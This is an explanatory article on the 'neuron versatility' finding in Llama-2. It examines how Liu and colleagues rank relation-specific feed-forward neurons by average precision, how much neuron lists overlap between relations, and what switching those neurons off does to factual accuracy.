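# Neuron versatility: why single neurons in language models serve several weakly related relations

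## Neurons, relations and the claim that neurons are shared

Neuron versatility means that a neuron in a large language model that is closely linked to one kind of fact, such as who runs a company, can also be linked to other kinds, including some that have little to do with the first. The term comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, who studied the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They explain that a model has a fixed number of neurons but there are very many possible kinds of fact, so some neurons serve more than one kind. They later connected the pattern to two older ideas about neural networks, polysemanticity and superposition. How well that connection holds depends a good deal on what one counts as a neuron.

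### Facts as triples

Each fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object. In (NVIDIA, company_ceo, Jensen Huang), the subject is NVIDIA, the object is Jensen Huang, and the relation company_ceo links a company to its chief executive. (Panasonic, company_ceo, Kazuhiro Tsuga) is a different fact with the same relation.

To test a model on such a fact, Liu and colleagues turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and have the model generate two tokens (words or word fragments). They count the answer as correct if those tokens match the first two tokens of the object. They took their facts from an existing dataset of 25 relations and kept the 12 relations with more than 300 facts each.

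| Relation | Example subject | Example object |
|---|---|---|
| company_ceo | Panasonic Corporation | Kazuhiro Tsuga |
| company_hq | Cadillac | Detroit |
| landmark_continent | Elbe | Europe |
| landmark_country | Namba Station | Japan |
| person_father | Ronald Reagan | Jack Reagan |
| person_mother | Demi Moore | Virginia King |
| person_occupation | Martin Burrell | politician |
| person_plays_instrument | Anson Funderburgh | guitar |
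| person_pro_sport | Frédéric Piquionne | soccer |
| person_sport_position | Ju Yingzhi | midfielder |
| product_company | Jeep Grand Cherokee | Chrysler |
| star_constellation | 50 Persei E | Perseus |

Earlier researchers had linked individual facts to "knowledge neurons". Liu and colleagues asked whether a model also has neurons for the relation itself, which would react to a question about any company's chief executive and help the model produce the right sort of answer. They used average precision to rank every neuron by how well its output separates one relation's prompts from prompts about other relations, and called the top 3,000 for each relation its relation-specific neurons. The name is a little misleading, because the same neuron can rank high for several relations, such as company_ceo and company_hq.

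### The feed-forward layer

Llama-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. The 7B model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for every token in the text and passes these lists through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the end of the prompt can use information from the word "NVIDIA" near its middle. The feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately.

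Each part computes an update and adds it to the numbers already in the list instead of overwriting them. In the Llama 2 code of MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, a single line adds the feed-forward output to this running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so it works as a shared workspace.

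A plain feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first expands the token's list of numbers into a longer list, with one value for each hidden unit. A simple non-linear function then damps the negative values, and the second matrix compresses the result into an update of the original length. A hidden unit's weights in the first matrix determine which inputs activate it, and its weights in the second determine what it adds to the residual stream when active. Earlier researchers described feed-forward layers as key-value memories in roughly this sense, and this is why Liu and colleagues looked for relation neurons there.

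Llama-2 has a gated version with three matrices: gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj. A code listing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and their files, gives the formula for Llama 3, whose feed-forward layer has the same form:

output = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here x is the token's list at the layer's input, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for large positive z.

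In the 7B model, the matrices gate_proj and up_proj each turn the 4,096 incoming numbers into 11,008 numbers. SiLU acts only on the gate values. Each gate value then multiplies the up value in the same position, which gives 11,008 hidden values, and down_proj turns these back into 4,096 numbers for the residual stream.

The gate controls how much of the up value gets through. Suppose the up value is −2. If the gate output is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86 and the hidden value is about −5.7. If the gate output is −6, SiLU gives about −0.015 and the hidden value is only about 0.03.

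### What counts as a neuron

Most writers on transformers would call each of those 11,008 hidden values a neuron. Liu and colleagues use a broader definition. For them a neuron is one column of a weight matrix, meaning the set of weights that maps the whole input of the matrix to a single number, and they apply this to all three feed-forward matrices. The configuration file for Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face supplies the sizes, from which their total follows:

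32 layers × (11,008 + 11,008 + 4,096) = 32 × 26,112 = 835,584 neurons

Under the narrower definition, the same model has 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 neurons, less than half as many. For the 13B model, which has 40 layers, Liu and colleagues count 1,310,720 feed-forward neurons. The attention matrices of the 7B model would add 524,288 neurons, but the main analysis leaves them out.

The broader definition counts gate and up outputs as separate neurons, even though switching off either one in the same position has the same effect. Both feed a single product, and because SiLU(0) is 0, setting either to zero makes that product zero. The 704,512 gate and up neurons therefore correspond to only 352,256 hidden values that can be switched off, and a list of 3,000 neurons may include both neurons for the same hidden value.

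In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues drew the 3,000 neurons from one matrix at a time. Switching off gate_proj neurons gave results similar to those for the mixed set, while switching off up_proj neurons had little effect on most relations. Zeroing either the gate_proj or the up_proj neuron at a given position has the same effect on the model, so the difference must come from which positions the ranking selected.

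Each layer has 4,096 down_proj neurons, and the 131,072 across all layers make up about 16% of the total neuron count. Their outputs are the coordinates of the update that the layer adds to the residual stream. They are not hidden units in the usual sense, because no gate or non-linear function acts on them one by one before the addition.

According to Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, single neurons are meaningful objects of study when the architecture treats their directions differently from all others. A non-linear function applied to each value separately has this effect. They call such directions a privileged basis. Without one, there is no particular reason to expect anything the network represents to line up with a single coordinate.

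The residual stream is close to that second case. If we rotated its coordinate system and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, all its coordinates would change but the model would give the same answers. (We would first have to move the scaling weights in the model's normalisation steps into the neighbouring matrices, which is possible.) Everything a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream passes through the same 4,096 coordinates, so two unrelated updates will usually both affect any given coordinate. We therefore learn less about how the model organises its knowledge when two relations share a down_proj neuron than when they share a gate neuron.

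Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the original team, report in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* that the choice of internal signal used to identify the neurons affects the results. They also conclude that the entanglement between relations is structural and does not come merely from relations having subjects in common. The sharing therefore seems to be real, but any particular figure for it depends on the method.

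### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, for example that a text is in French or that its subject is a company. Bereska and Gavves define it more strictly, as a unit of representation with no simpler independent parts. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of values across a layer's neurons. That pattern may involve one neuron or many.

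A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. A common example, also used by Bereska and Gavves, is a neuron in an image model that activates for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Someone who saw only the cat pictures would call it a cat detector and miss its response to cars.

Such neurons are common in language models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that studied relations, treats widespread polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to explaining models neuron by neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) finds that even the neurons that stand out most for a given concept are consistently polysemantic. A high rank for one concept is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no other role.

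Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, reading one feature picks up traces of others, but the benefit of representing more features can outweigh this interference if only a few features are active at any one time. Small artificial networks, known as toy models, behave this way under suitable conditions.

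Polysemanticity is observed in individual neurons, and superposition is a theory about a whole layer that would explain it. The two terms often appear together and are easy to confuse. Bereska and Gavves also list two other possible explanations for polysemanticity. Features may point at an angle to the neurons, which would make neurons look polysemantic even in a layer with room for every feature, or noise during training may spread features over several neurons.

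### The versatility claim and its revision

Liu and colleagues attribute three properties to relation-specific neurons: versatility, cumulativity and neuron interference. Cumulativity means that many neurons contribute jointly to a relation and that switching off more of them damages more facts. Neuron interference means that switching off one relation's neurons can improve answers about another relation.

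In their February 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues call neurons versatile because some associate strongly with more than one relation, which they attribute to the number of neurons being finite and the number of possible relations being vast. They found it surprising that even two relations with little in common may depend on some of the same neurons, and that switching those neurons off can lower accuracy on both.

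That is three claims. The first is that neurons are shared because there are too few of them for the number of relations. The second is that sharing occurs, which one can check by comparing the lists of top-ranked neurons and by switching neurons off. The third is about which relations share neurons. The paper provides evidence about the second and third. The first is an argument, and no experiment varies the number of neurons while holding everything else fixed. The 7B and 13B models differ in size, but also in their random starting values.

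Liu and colleagues released a preprint in February and published the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The abstract's main sentence on versatility stayed the same, but the introduction related the finding to different work. The February version compared versatility with reports that some neurons are shared across languages and tasks. The revised text of October 2025 instead cites work on polysemanticity and superposition.

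If a neuron helps with company_ceo in both English and German, the natural interpretation is that it represents the relation itself and that the model uses it in both languages. Such a neuron could be fully monosemantic, whereas a polysemantic neuron represents several unrelated things. The measurements behind the versatility claim could fit either kind of neuron, because a relation is a category in a dataset and may not correspond to any single feature inside the model. For example, a neuron that ranks high for both company_ceo and company_hq might just respond to companies.

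Even less related relations may share neurons because they have a feature in common. In the preprint's main example, switching off the neurons for star_constellation also lowers accuracy on landmark_continent. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations may involve an abstract notion of location. If they are right, this shared feature explains the result without polysemanticity or superposition. The link between the result and those two ideas is an interpretation that needs its own tests.

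## How neurons are assigned to a relation

A neuron counts as shared when it appears on the lists for two or more relations, so what sharing means depends on how Liu and colleagues compile those lists.

### The facts and the prompts

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, compiled the facts to study whether a model gets from a subject to an object by a simple linear calculation. Their dataset has 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 about common sense, 6 about language and 7 about social bias, such as which gender a model associates with an occupation. Liu and colleagues report 25 relations, so they probably used only the factual group.

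Their selection does not quite follow their own rule of more than 300 facts per relation. The 12 relations include company_ceo, for which Hernandez and colleagues list only 298 facts, but omit a person's native language, for which they list 919. The preprint gives no reason for this. The choice also affects the lists for other relations, because each relation's prompts serve as comparison material for the others.

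Liu and colleagues set aside 50 randomly chosen facts per relation for later tests. They turn the remaining facts into prompts using templates from the same dataset. Some relations have two templates, such as "Panasonic Corporation's CEO is?" and "The CEO of Panasonic Corporation is?", while others have one, such as "Elbe is on the continent of?". Every English prompt ends with "Answer:".

Liu and colleagues then discard the prompts that the model answers wrongly, because they expect relation neurons to be active when the model finds the right answer. This can remove a large share of the facts. In tests by Hernandez and colleagues, LLaMA-13B, a predecessor of the Llama-2 models, named the right chief executive for about 156 of the 298 companies, even though each prompt began with five solved examples. Liu and colleagues' prompts include no solved examples. The 7B and 13B models get different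 facts right, so their lists of relation neurons are based on partly different prompts.

The remaining prompts are the positive examples for the relation. For each one, Liu and colleagues randomly draw four prompts from the other relations as negative examples. They report that changing the random seed in preliminary experiments had little effect on which neurons were selected.

### Scoring and ranking

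The next step is to run all these prompts through the model and record the output of every feed-forward neuron at every token. Liu and colleagues average each neuron's outputs over the T tokens of a prompt, leaving out any padding:

output of neuron m on prompt j = (1/T) × (output at token 1 + … + output at token T)

This gives one number per neuron and prompt. The number serves as a guess about whether the prompt concerns the relation, with a higher number meaning "more likely". Average precision measures how good the guesses are.

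To calculate average precision, we sort the prompts from the highest output to the lowest. Precision at a given rank is the share of positive prompts among all prompts down to that rank. Average precision is the mean of these values at the ranks where the positive prompts stand:

AP = (1/P) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + P/r_P)

Here P is the number of positive prompts, r₁ is the rank of the first one, r₂ that of the second, and so on. Suppose there are 2 positive and 8 negative prompts, and the positive ones rank first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so AP = (1/1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83.

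A neuron scores 1 if its output is higher on every positive prompt than on every negative one. With hundreds of prompts, a neuron whose output is unrelated to the relation scores about 0.2, because one prompt in five is positive. With only ten prompts, as in the example, lucky orderings raise the average score for such a neuron to about 0.37. The score depends only on the order of the prompts, so a neuron whose output consistently rises from 0.010 to 0.011 on the relation's prompts gets the same score as one whose output consistently rises from 0 to 5.

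Each relation's list contains its top 3,000 neurons, which are 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues defend this number with tests of list sizes from 10 to 50,000. Switching off a relation's neurons had little average effect on the other relations until the list reached somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons. The choice of cut-off therefore accounts for some of the specificity that the name "relation-specific" suggests.

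### Where the method comes from

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) introduced the scoring method in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* to find neurons in GPT-2 that respond to a concept such as "bird" or to one sense of the word "lead". They used more negative sentences (those without the concept) than positive ones because negative sentences vary much more. Liu and colleagues cite the first author under his second surname, Cuadros.

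The ranking was checked by forcing the neurons for "man" to their usual values for that concept while GPT-2 continued the words "The nurse said that". Forcing the top 30 made "he" more likely than forcing any lower-ranked group of 30 tested, but the probability of "he" rose again for the neurons ranked 121 to 150. The ranking therefore finds useful neurons but places some of them well below the top.

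*On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to look in Llama-2 and other models for neurons tied to one of six languages. Liu and colleagues combine parts of both versions.

| | Target | Summary over tokens | Neurons kept | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues | Concepts | Maximum | Highest-ranked, up to 300 | Set to the mean on positive texts |
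| Kojima and colleagues | Languages | Average | 1,000 highest and 1,000 lowest | Set to the median on positive texts |
| Liu and colleagues | Relations | Average | 3,000 highest | Set to zero |

Suau and colleagues found that setting a concept's neurons to zero did not remove the concept from the model's text, although forcing them on could add it. Liu and colleagues' experiments also depend on zeroing, but they zero far more neurons than Suau and colleagues did, and accuracy falls on most relations. The evidence that the model relies on the neurons they list therefore comes from their own tests, not from the earlier work.

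The neurons' locations offer some reassurance about the method. Most of Kojima and colleagues' language neurons are in the first and last few layers, while most relation neurons are in the middle ones. Since the scoring is nearly the same for both groups, the difference probably reflects what the texts are about rather than the scoring.

### What a high score leaves open

Because Liu and colleagues score each relation separately, only the negative prompts work against a neuron's entering several lists. They lower its score if it is also active on other relations, but the size of the penalty depends on how many relations there are. Assume that each of the 11 other relations supplies an equal share of the negatives, and take a neuron that is equally active on m of the 12 relations and less active on the rest. With many prompts, its score for each of the m relations is about

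AP = 11 / (11 + 4(m − 1))

| Relations on which the neuron is active (m) | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.20 |

A neuron active on two relations still scores well on both, at 0.73, but it makes the top 3,000 only if few enough neurons score higher. A neuron active on six relations scores only a little better than chance, so the lists will tend to leave out the most versatile neurons.

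By the same arithmetic, the score depends on which relations are in the dataset. A neuron that merely responds to company names would score about 0.73 for both company_ceo and company_hq, the only relations with companies as subjects. A neuron that merely responds to people's names would score about 0.35 for each of the six relations with people as subjects. A neuron that responds to star names could score 1.00 for star_constellation, the only relation with stars as subjects, even if it has nothing to do with constellations. Drawing new negatives cannot reveal this problem, because every draw comes from the same 12 relations.

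A high-ranking neuron might serve a type of subject, a phrase or a common answer rather than the relation itself, and the test on 50 held-out facts doesn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues argue that these facts share no entities with the ones used to find the neurons, so any drop in accuracy on them must be due to the relation. But the held-out questions have the same wording and the same type of subject, such as stars. Some answers must also repeat, because the dataset places 947 landmarks on only seven continents. Two of their other experiments count against the simplest versions of these alternatives. Neurons that they found with English prompts usually matter in other languages too, and a separate search for neurons tied to types of subject produced mostly different neurons.

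A model may also not treat the dataset's relations as separate. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear approximation of how a model answers prompts about one relation often works for another relation that involves the same property. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the approximations for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were roughly interchangeable. These results are for linear maps, not neurons, but if something similar holds for neurons, the neuron lists for two relations may overlap because both relation labels correspond to a single property inside the model.

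Only neurons whose output is high on a relation's prompts score well. A neuron whose output is always lower on those prompts than on others separates them just as well, yet with four negatives per positive it scores about 0.11, which is worse than an uninformative neuron. Kojima and colleagues therefore also kept the lowest-ranked neurons. When Llama-2-7B wrote without a prompt, its text was in the target language 14.5% of the time, averaged over the six languages. Forcing the top 1,000 neurons raised this to only 15.3%, while forcing the bottom 1,000 raised it to 20.5% and forcing both groups raised it to 35.7%. Liu and colleagues keep only the top of the ranking, so their lists may omit neurons that matter just as much.

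For up_proj neurons, the preference for high output is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of such a neuron's weights, and of the down_proj weights that read the matching hidden value, would leave the model's answers unchanged but move the neuron from one end of the ranking to the other. The neuron's score also does not depend on whether the matching gate lets its output through. This could partly explain why switching off the top-ranked up_proj neurons had little effect on most relations.

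Averaging over tokens suits languages better than relations, because every word of a text indicates its language, but only a few words of a relation prompt concern the relation. Information in Llama-2 flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "Elbe is on the continent of?" the outputs at "Elbe" can reflect the subject but not the relation. They still count as much in the average as the outputs at "continent".

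Prompt length can distort the average too. A neuron that outputs 6 at the word "Answer" in every prompt and 0 elsewhere averages 0.6 over a ten-token prompt and 0.4 over a fifteen-token one. It could rank high for a relation just because that relation's prompts are short.

Average precision also scores each neuron separately. If the model represents a relation by a pattern across many neurons, each neuron's score may be unremarkable. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that they treat neurons as independent when selecting them, and suggest that studying them jointly might work better.

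Every relation is assigned 3,000 neurons, but the number the model uses seems to vary a lot between relations. Switching off just 50 neurons cuts accuracy on star_constellation from 80% to 50%, while person_occupation keeps about 20% accuracy even without its top 50,000. If a relation has only 500 useful neurons, the next 2,500 in the ranking fill up its list. Many of these may simply respond to the relation's type of subject and so rank high for other relations too, which would exaggerate how many neurons relations share. If a relation has 10,000 useful neurons, the cut-off excludes most of them, including any shared ones ranked below the top 3,000.

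## Which relations share neurons, and what happens when they are switched off

Liu and colleagues listed 3,000 neurons for each relation and counted how many neurons each pair of relations shared. Because overlap alone doesn't show whether the model needs the shared neurons for both relations, they also ran a long series of deactivation tests. When one relation's neurons are switched off, the other relations that the model handles worse are often not the ones that share the most neurons with it.

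### How much the lists overlap

In the 7B model, the lists for person_father and person_mother share 2,053 neurons, or 68% of each list. This overlap is unsurprising because the two relations share many celebrity subjects and their English prompts differ by one word ("Ronald Reagan's father is named?" and "Ronald Reagan's mother is named?").

Other pairs of relations share at most ten subjects and few objects, yet many of their neuron lists overlap. The lists for person_occupation and person_sport_position share 297 neurons, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a sport being roughly an occupation. They also found extensive overlap between relations with the same type of subject, such as company_ceo and company_hq, and between relations with the same type of answer, such as company_ceo and person_father, whose answers are both people's names.

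To judge these numbers we need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. If someone drew two lists of 3,000 at random from all the feed-forward neurons of the 7B model, the expected number in common would be

3,000 × 3,000 / 835,584 ≈ 11

with a typical variation of about 3 in either direction. For the 13B model the figure is about 7. Real lists, however, are concentrated in the middle layers, and this alone makes two lists more likely to meet.

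| Where both lists are assumed to lie (7B model) | Neurons available | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the feed-forward layers | 835,584 | 11 |
| Only in 16 of the 32 layers | 417,792 | 22 |
| Only in 8 layers | 208,896 | 43 |
| Only among the gate_proj neurons of 8 layers | 88,064 | 102 |

Even under the last, rather extreme assumption, 297 is almost three times the expected number, so coincidence is a poor explanation for the larger overlaps. They could still have a mundane common cause, such as prompts of similar wording or length. Some of the 297 may also be gate and up neurons for the same hidden value, in which case the two relations share fewer than 297 separate units.

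In the 13B model, quite different sets of relations share neurons. Several relations that involve a location, including company_hq, landmark_country and star_constellation, have many neurons in common, and Liu and colleagues were surprised to find no such pattern in the smaller model. Meta trained both models on the same data, and the relations have the same meanings in both, so similarity in meaning alone doesn't determine which relations share neurons.

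### Switching off a relation's own neurons

In their basic test, Liu and colleagues switched off all 3,000 neurons on a relation's list and asked the model about that relation. For comparison, they switched off 3,000 neurons chosen at random and averaged the results over ten such draws.

When Liu and colleagues switched off a relation's own neurons, accuracy fell clearly on the prompts they had used to find those neurons, whereas switching off random neurons hardly changed it. Accuracy could not rise on these prompts, because the researchers had already removed every prompt that the model answered wrongly. The 50 held-out facts per relation give a fairer test, since they include questions that the intact model gets wrong. Accuracy on them also fell notably for most relations in both models, though the drop was moderate for a few, such as product_company.

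Random neurons are a weak comparison because they come from all layers, while the relation neurons cluster in the middle ones. Many random neurons also probably have outputs close to zero on these prompts, so setting them to zero changes little. The lists for the other 11 relations are a better comparison because they have the same length, were selected the same way and contain neurons from mostly the same layers. Switching off another relation's list had little effect on average, so the drop on a relation's own questions seems to depend on which neurons are off, not just on how many.

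With the 3,000 neurons switched off, the models still answered some questions correctly in every case except landmark_country in the 13B model, where accuracy fell to zero.

### Effects on other relations

For the cross-relation tests, Liu and colleagues express the damage as a share of the original accuracy:

accuracy drop = (original accuracy − accuracy with the other relation's neurons off) / original accuracy

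If accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the drop is 30/80, or 0.375. A negative value means that the model did better with the neurons off. There are 12 × 11 = 132 such results for each model, and Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the two models. They do single out several cases:

| Neurons switched off | Relation tested | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| person_pro_sport | person_sport_position | Large drop | Large drop |
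| person_sport_position | person_pro_sport | No large drop | No large drop |
| star_constellation | landmark_continent | Drop | Drop |
| company_ceo | company_hq | Small gain | Small gain |
| landmark_country | landmark_continent | Gain | Drop |

Switching off the person_father neurons also lowers accuracy on person_mother, as one would expect when this removes two-thirds of the person_mother list as well.

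For most relations, switching off another relation's neurons does less damage in the 13B model than in the 7B model. However, switching off the landmark_country neurons in the 13B model strongly affects several other location relations, which matches the overlap between their neuron lists. The person_mother and person_occupation relations are also sensitive to the loss of other relations' neurons.

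The sport relations are the preprint's first example of versatility, but shared neurons explain them poorly. When Liu and colleagues switch off the person_sport_position list, including any neurons it shares with the person_pro_sport list, the model can still name people's sports about as well as before. The shared neurons therefore seem to matter little for person_pro_sport. Switching off the person_pro_sport list does make the model worse at naming positions, and that drop must come either from shared neurons that matter only for positions or from neurons on the person_pro_sport list alone.

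Liu and colleagues themselves offer a more plausible explanation. The model probably has to work out the sport before the position, because "midfielder" only makes sense for someone who plays a sport such as soccer. If so, person_sport_position depends on the result of an earlier calculation, which doesn't require any neuron to serve two relations.

The neuron lists for the two company relations overlap extensively, yet the model answers questions about headquarters slightly better when the company_ceo neurons are switched off. Liu and colleagues note that a high overlap need not mean that two relations affect each other strongly.

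This leaves star_constellation and landmark_continent as the main evidence for versatility between less related relations. The drop on landmark_continent appears in both models, although location relations overlap extensively only in the 13B model.

### How large an effect has to be

Since each relation has only 50 held-out facts, one changed answer moves its accuracy by two percentage points. (Some relations have two prompt templates, but two questions about the same fact are not independent, so the second template adds little.)

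We can work out a rough error bar from the number of answers that change. Suppose switching off a list of neurons turns b of the 50 answers from correct to wrong and c from wrong to correct. Accuracy falls by (b − c)/50, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/50. If seven answers become wrong and three become correct, accuracy falls by 8 points with a standard error of about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 20.

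When all the changed answers go the same way, six changes are enough to pass a sign test at the usual 5% level, but five are not. A drop or gain of less than 12 points is therefore hard to distinguish from luck in the choice of facts. A 12-point drop is a relative drop of 0.15 if the original accuracy was 80%, but 0.6 if it was 20%, so a few changed answers can produce a large relative change in relations that the model answers poorly.

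With 132 results for each model, up to six or seven could pass a 5% significance test by chance, even if no list had any real effect on another relation. Liu and colleagues report no significance tests for these results. The star_constellation effect recurs in a second model, which supports it, but they picked it out after seeing all the results, and the 13B test uses the same 50 landmarks. Repeating the test with new landmarks would be an easy and useful check.

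### When accuracy improves

Switching off one relation's neurons can also improve the model's accuracy on another relation, an effect called neuron interference. This differs from the interference between overlapping features that the theory of superposition describes. Liu and colleagues found neuron interference more often in the 7B model and suggest that a smaller model has less room to keep relations separate.

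Liu and colleagues found that switching off the landmark_country neurons improves performance on landmark_continent in the 7B model. Some of these neurons may push the model towards a country's name whenever a landmark comes up, which could lead it to answer "Germany" instead of "Europe" when the question asks for a continent. In the 13B model, switching off the landmark_country neurons worsens performance on landmark_continent, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger model may use the country to help predict the continent.

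Their most striking example is person_mother, which improves in the 7B model under 5 of the 11 other deactivations, mostly of less related relations. This count is weak evidence of interference, because accuracy would also rise in nearly half of the cases if switching off an irrelevant list merely changed a few answers at random. The evidence has to come from the size of the gains, and by the estimate above, a gain would need to be at least 12 points to be convincing. Liu and colleagues describe the gain on company_hq as small. It appears in both models, but many of the 132 pairs would improve in both by chance alone.

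If interference is real, it complicates the count of shared neurons. A neuron can be active on prompts for two relations but help with only one. It would then be on both relations' lists because of a flaw in how the model handles the second relation, and it would be odd to say that the neuron "serves" both.

### From 10 neurons to 50,000

Liu and colleagues also varied how many neurons they switched off. For most relations, accuracy falls substantially only when 3,000 or 10,000 neurons are off. A few relations are much more sensitive. For example, star_constellation and person_plays_instrument each lose a large part of their accuracy with just 50 neurons off. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer critical neurons.

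At the other extreme, accuracy on person_occupation and product_company never falls to zero in the 7B model, and in the 13B model it levels off as more neurons are switched off. Liu and colleagues suspect that both models have memorised these facts well. For product_company, *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* instead attributes this to the mix of different things in the category.

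Liu and colleagues call this pattern cumulativity. In the preprint, they used the term to mean that switching off more of a relation's neurons damages more of its facts. In the published abstract, they define it as many neurons contributing jointly, with no single neuron fully encoding a fact. The later definition makes a stronger claim, because accuracy could also fall step by step if each fact had its own small set of neurons and switching off more neurons affected more of these sets.

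A small experiment in the preprint helps tell these possibilities apart. Liu and colleagues took the held-out prompts that the model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but wrongly with the top 3,000 off. They then switched off only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000. If those 2,000 neurons alone held the facts, the model should fail again.

Mostly it did not. Over all 12 relations there were 103 such prompts, and the model failed on only 25 of them. For the other 78 it took the loss of both groups together to produce a wrong answer. The results differ between relations:

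| Relation | Prompts that failed only with 3,000 neurons off | Still failed with only the extra 2,000 off |
|---|---|---|
| star_constellation | 14 | 0 |
| company_ceo | 11 | 2 |
| person_pro_sport | 8 | 0 |
| person_sport_position | 20 | 11 |
| person_mother | 7 | 5 |
| Other seven relations | 43 | 7 |

So most of these facts have some redundancy. The model still gets them right after losing either group of neurons, but not after losing both. For person_sport_position and person_mother, switching off the lower-ranked group alone is often enough to make the model fail. If the model barely gets a fact right after losing its top 1,000 neurons, switching off any others might make it fail, so the experiment would be stronger with a further control that takes the extra 2,000 neurons from another relation's list.

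Some facts seem more fragile than others. Liu and colleagues called a fact resilient if the model still gets it right with the relation's 3,000 neurons switched off, and sensitive if it doesn't. Because Meta has not released Llama-2's training data, they estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object in Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens. Resilient facts were more frequent on average in all but three relations for the 7B model and all but two for the 13B model. The difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 for the 7B model).

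This is also a reason for caution about the cross-relation drops. If rare facts fail easily, a relation with many rare facts may lose accuracy after almost any large deactivation, whether or not the two relations share neurons.

This problem is clearest for the longest lists. Liu and colleagues consider the damage to other relations from switching off these neurons consistent with versatility, but they report the random comparison only for 3,000 neurons. Longer lists also overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 10,000 neurons would share about 120, and two of 50,000 would share about 3,000. Switching off 50,000 neurons removes 6% of the feed-forward total, and it would be surprising if that damaged nothing else.

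Perhaps more surprisingly, accuracy on the other relations seldom comes close to zero, even with 50,000 neurons switched off. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable specificity. The exception is company_hq, where switching off the top 50,000 neurons brings accuracy on all 12 relations close to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons support the model's general ability to produce text. If so, those neurons are shared in a rather trivial sense, because every relation needs them.

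### The same relation in other languages

Liu and colleagues also count transfer between languages as a form of versatility. They translated the held-out questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, taking names from the database Wikidata where possible and using Google Translate for the rest. When the 7B model got less than 30% right for a relation in some language, they reworded the question, but this did not always help for Chinese and Japanese.

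They then switched off the 3,000 neurons they had found with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all the languages, and the 13B results were similar. One exception is landmark_country in the 13B model, where switching off the neurons wipes out the relation in English but not in German. For at least this relation, the model must use some components in German that the English prompts did not identify.

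These results are some evidence that the listed neurons don't respond merely to the wording of the English templates. The German question about a chief executive has a different word order and doesn't end with "Answer:". But part of the prompt often stays the same. "Ronald Reagan" and "Jack Reagan" are spelled the same in German, Spanish and French, so a neuron that responds to the names of American celebrities would pass this test too. Liu and colleagues also compare the results in each language only with the intact model, not with the effect of switching off random neurons or those on another relation's list.

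The likely explanation, taken from earlier work on multilingual models, is that the middle layers handle questions from different languages in a common form close to English. This would make the neurons more general within one relation, but it isn't further evidence that a neuron serves two different relations.

### Relation neurons and concept neurons

A relation links two kinds of thing, and Liu and colleagues noticed that relations with larger overlaps usually have one of these kinds in common. They then used the same ranking method to find neurons for 11 concepts, such as company, landmark, star and person. Their prompts combined a subject with an uninformative phrase, as in "Lincoln has a", so that the continuation would depend on the subject rather than a particular relation.

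In the 13B model, the neuron list for company_ceo overlaps with the list for the concept company, and landmark_continent overlaps with landmark. The company_hq list overlaps with city, which is the type of answer that relation has. The person list has little in common with relations such as person_mother. In the 7B model, the person list overlaps more widely with the relations about people, while location concepts overlap mostly with landmark_country.

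This supports the idea that a shared concept accounts for some of the overlap between relations. It can't account for all of it, because most neurons are on a concept list or a relation list but not both. It is also uncertain whether the model needs the neurons on the concept lists. Liu and colleagues tested this by switching them off and asking 100 factual questions per concept. Accuracy fell sharply when the neurons for superheroes, Pokémon or stars were off. With the 3,000 person neurons off, the 13B model did about as well as before, and for presidents it improved. All the questions about presidents asked for dates, so the list may contain neurons for other kinds of knowledge about them.

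Two lists can thus overlap in neurons that do not measurably affect the answers. The concept person may have far more than 3,000 neurons, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or the ranking may have selected neurons that respond to people but contribute little to the model's answers about them.

### Shared lists and shared causes

Each cross-relation test switches off all the neurons listed for one relation, not just those it shares with the other. The tests therefore don't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that switching off shared neurons lowers accuracy on both relations.

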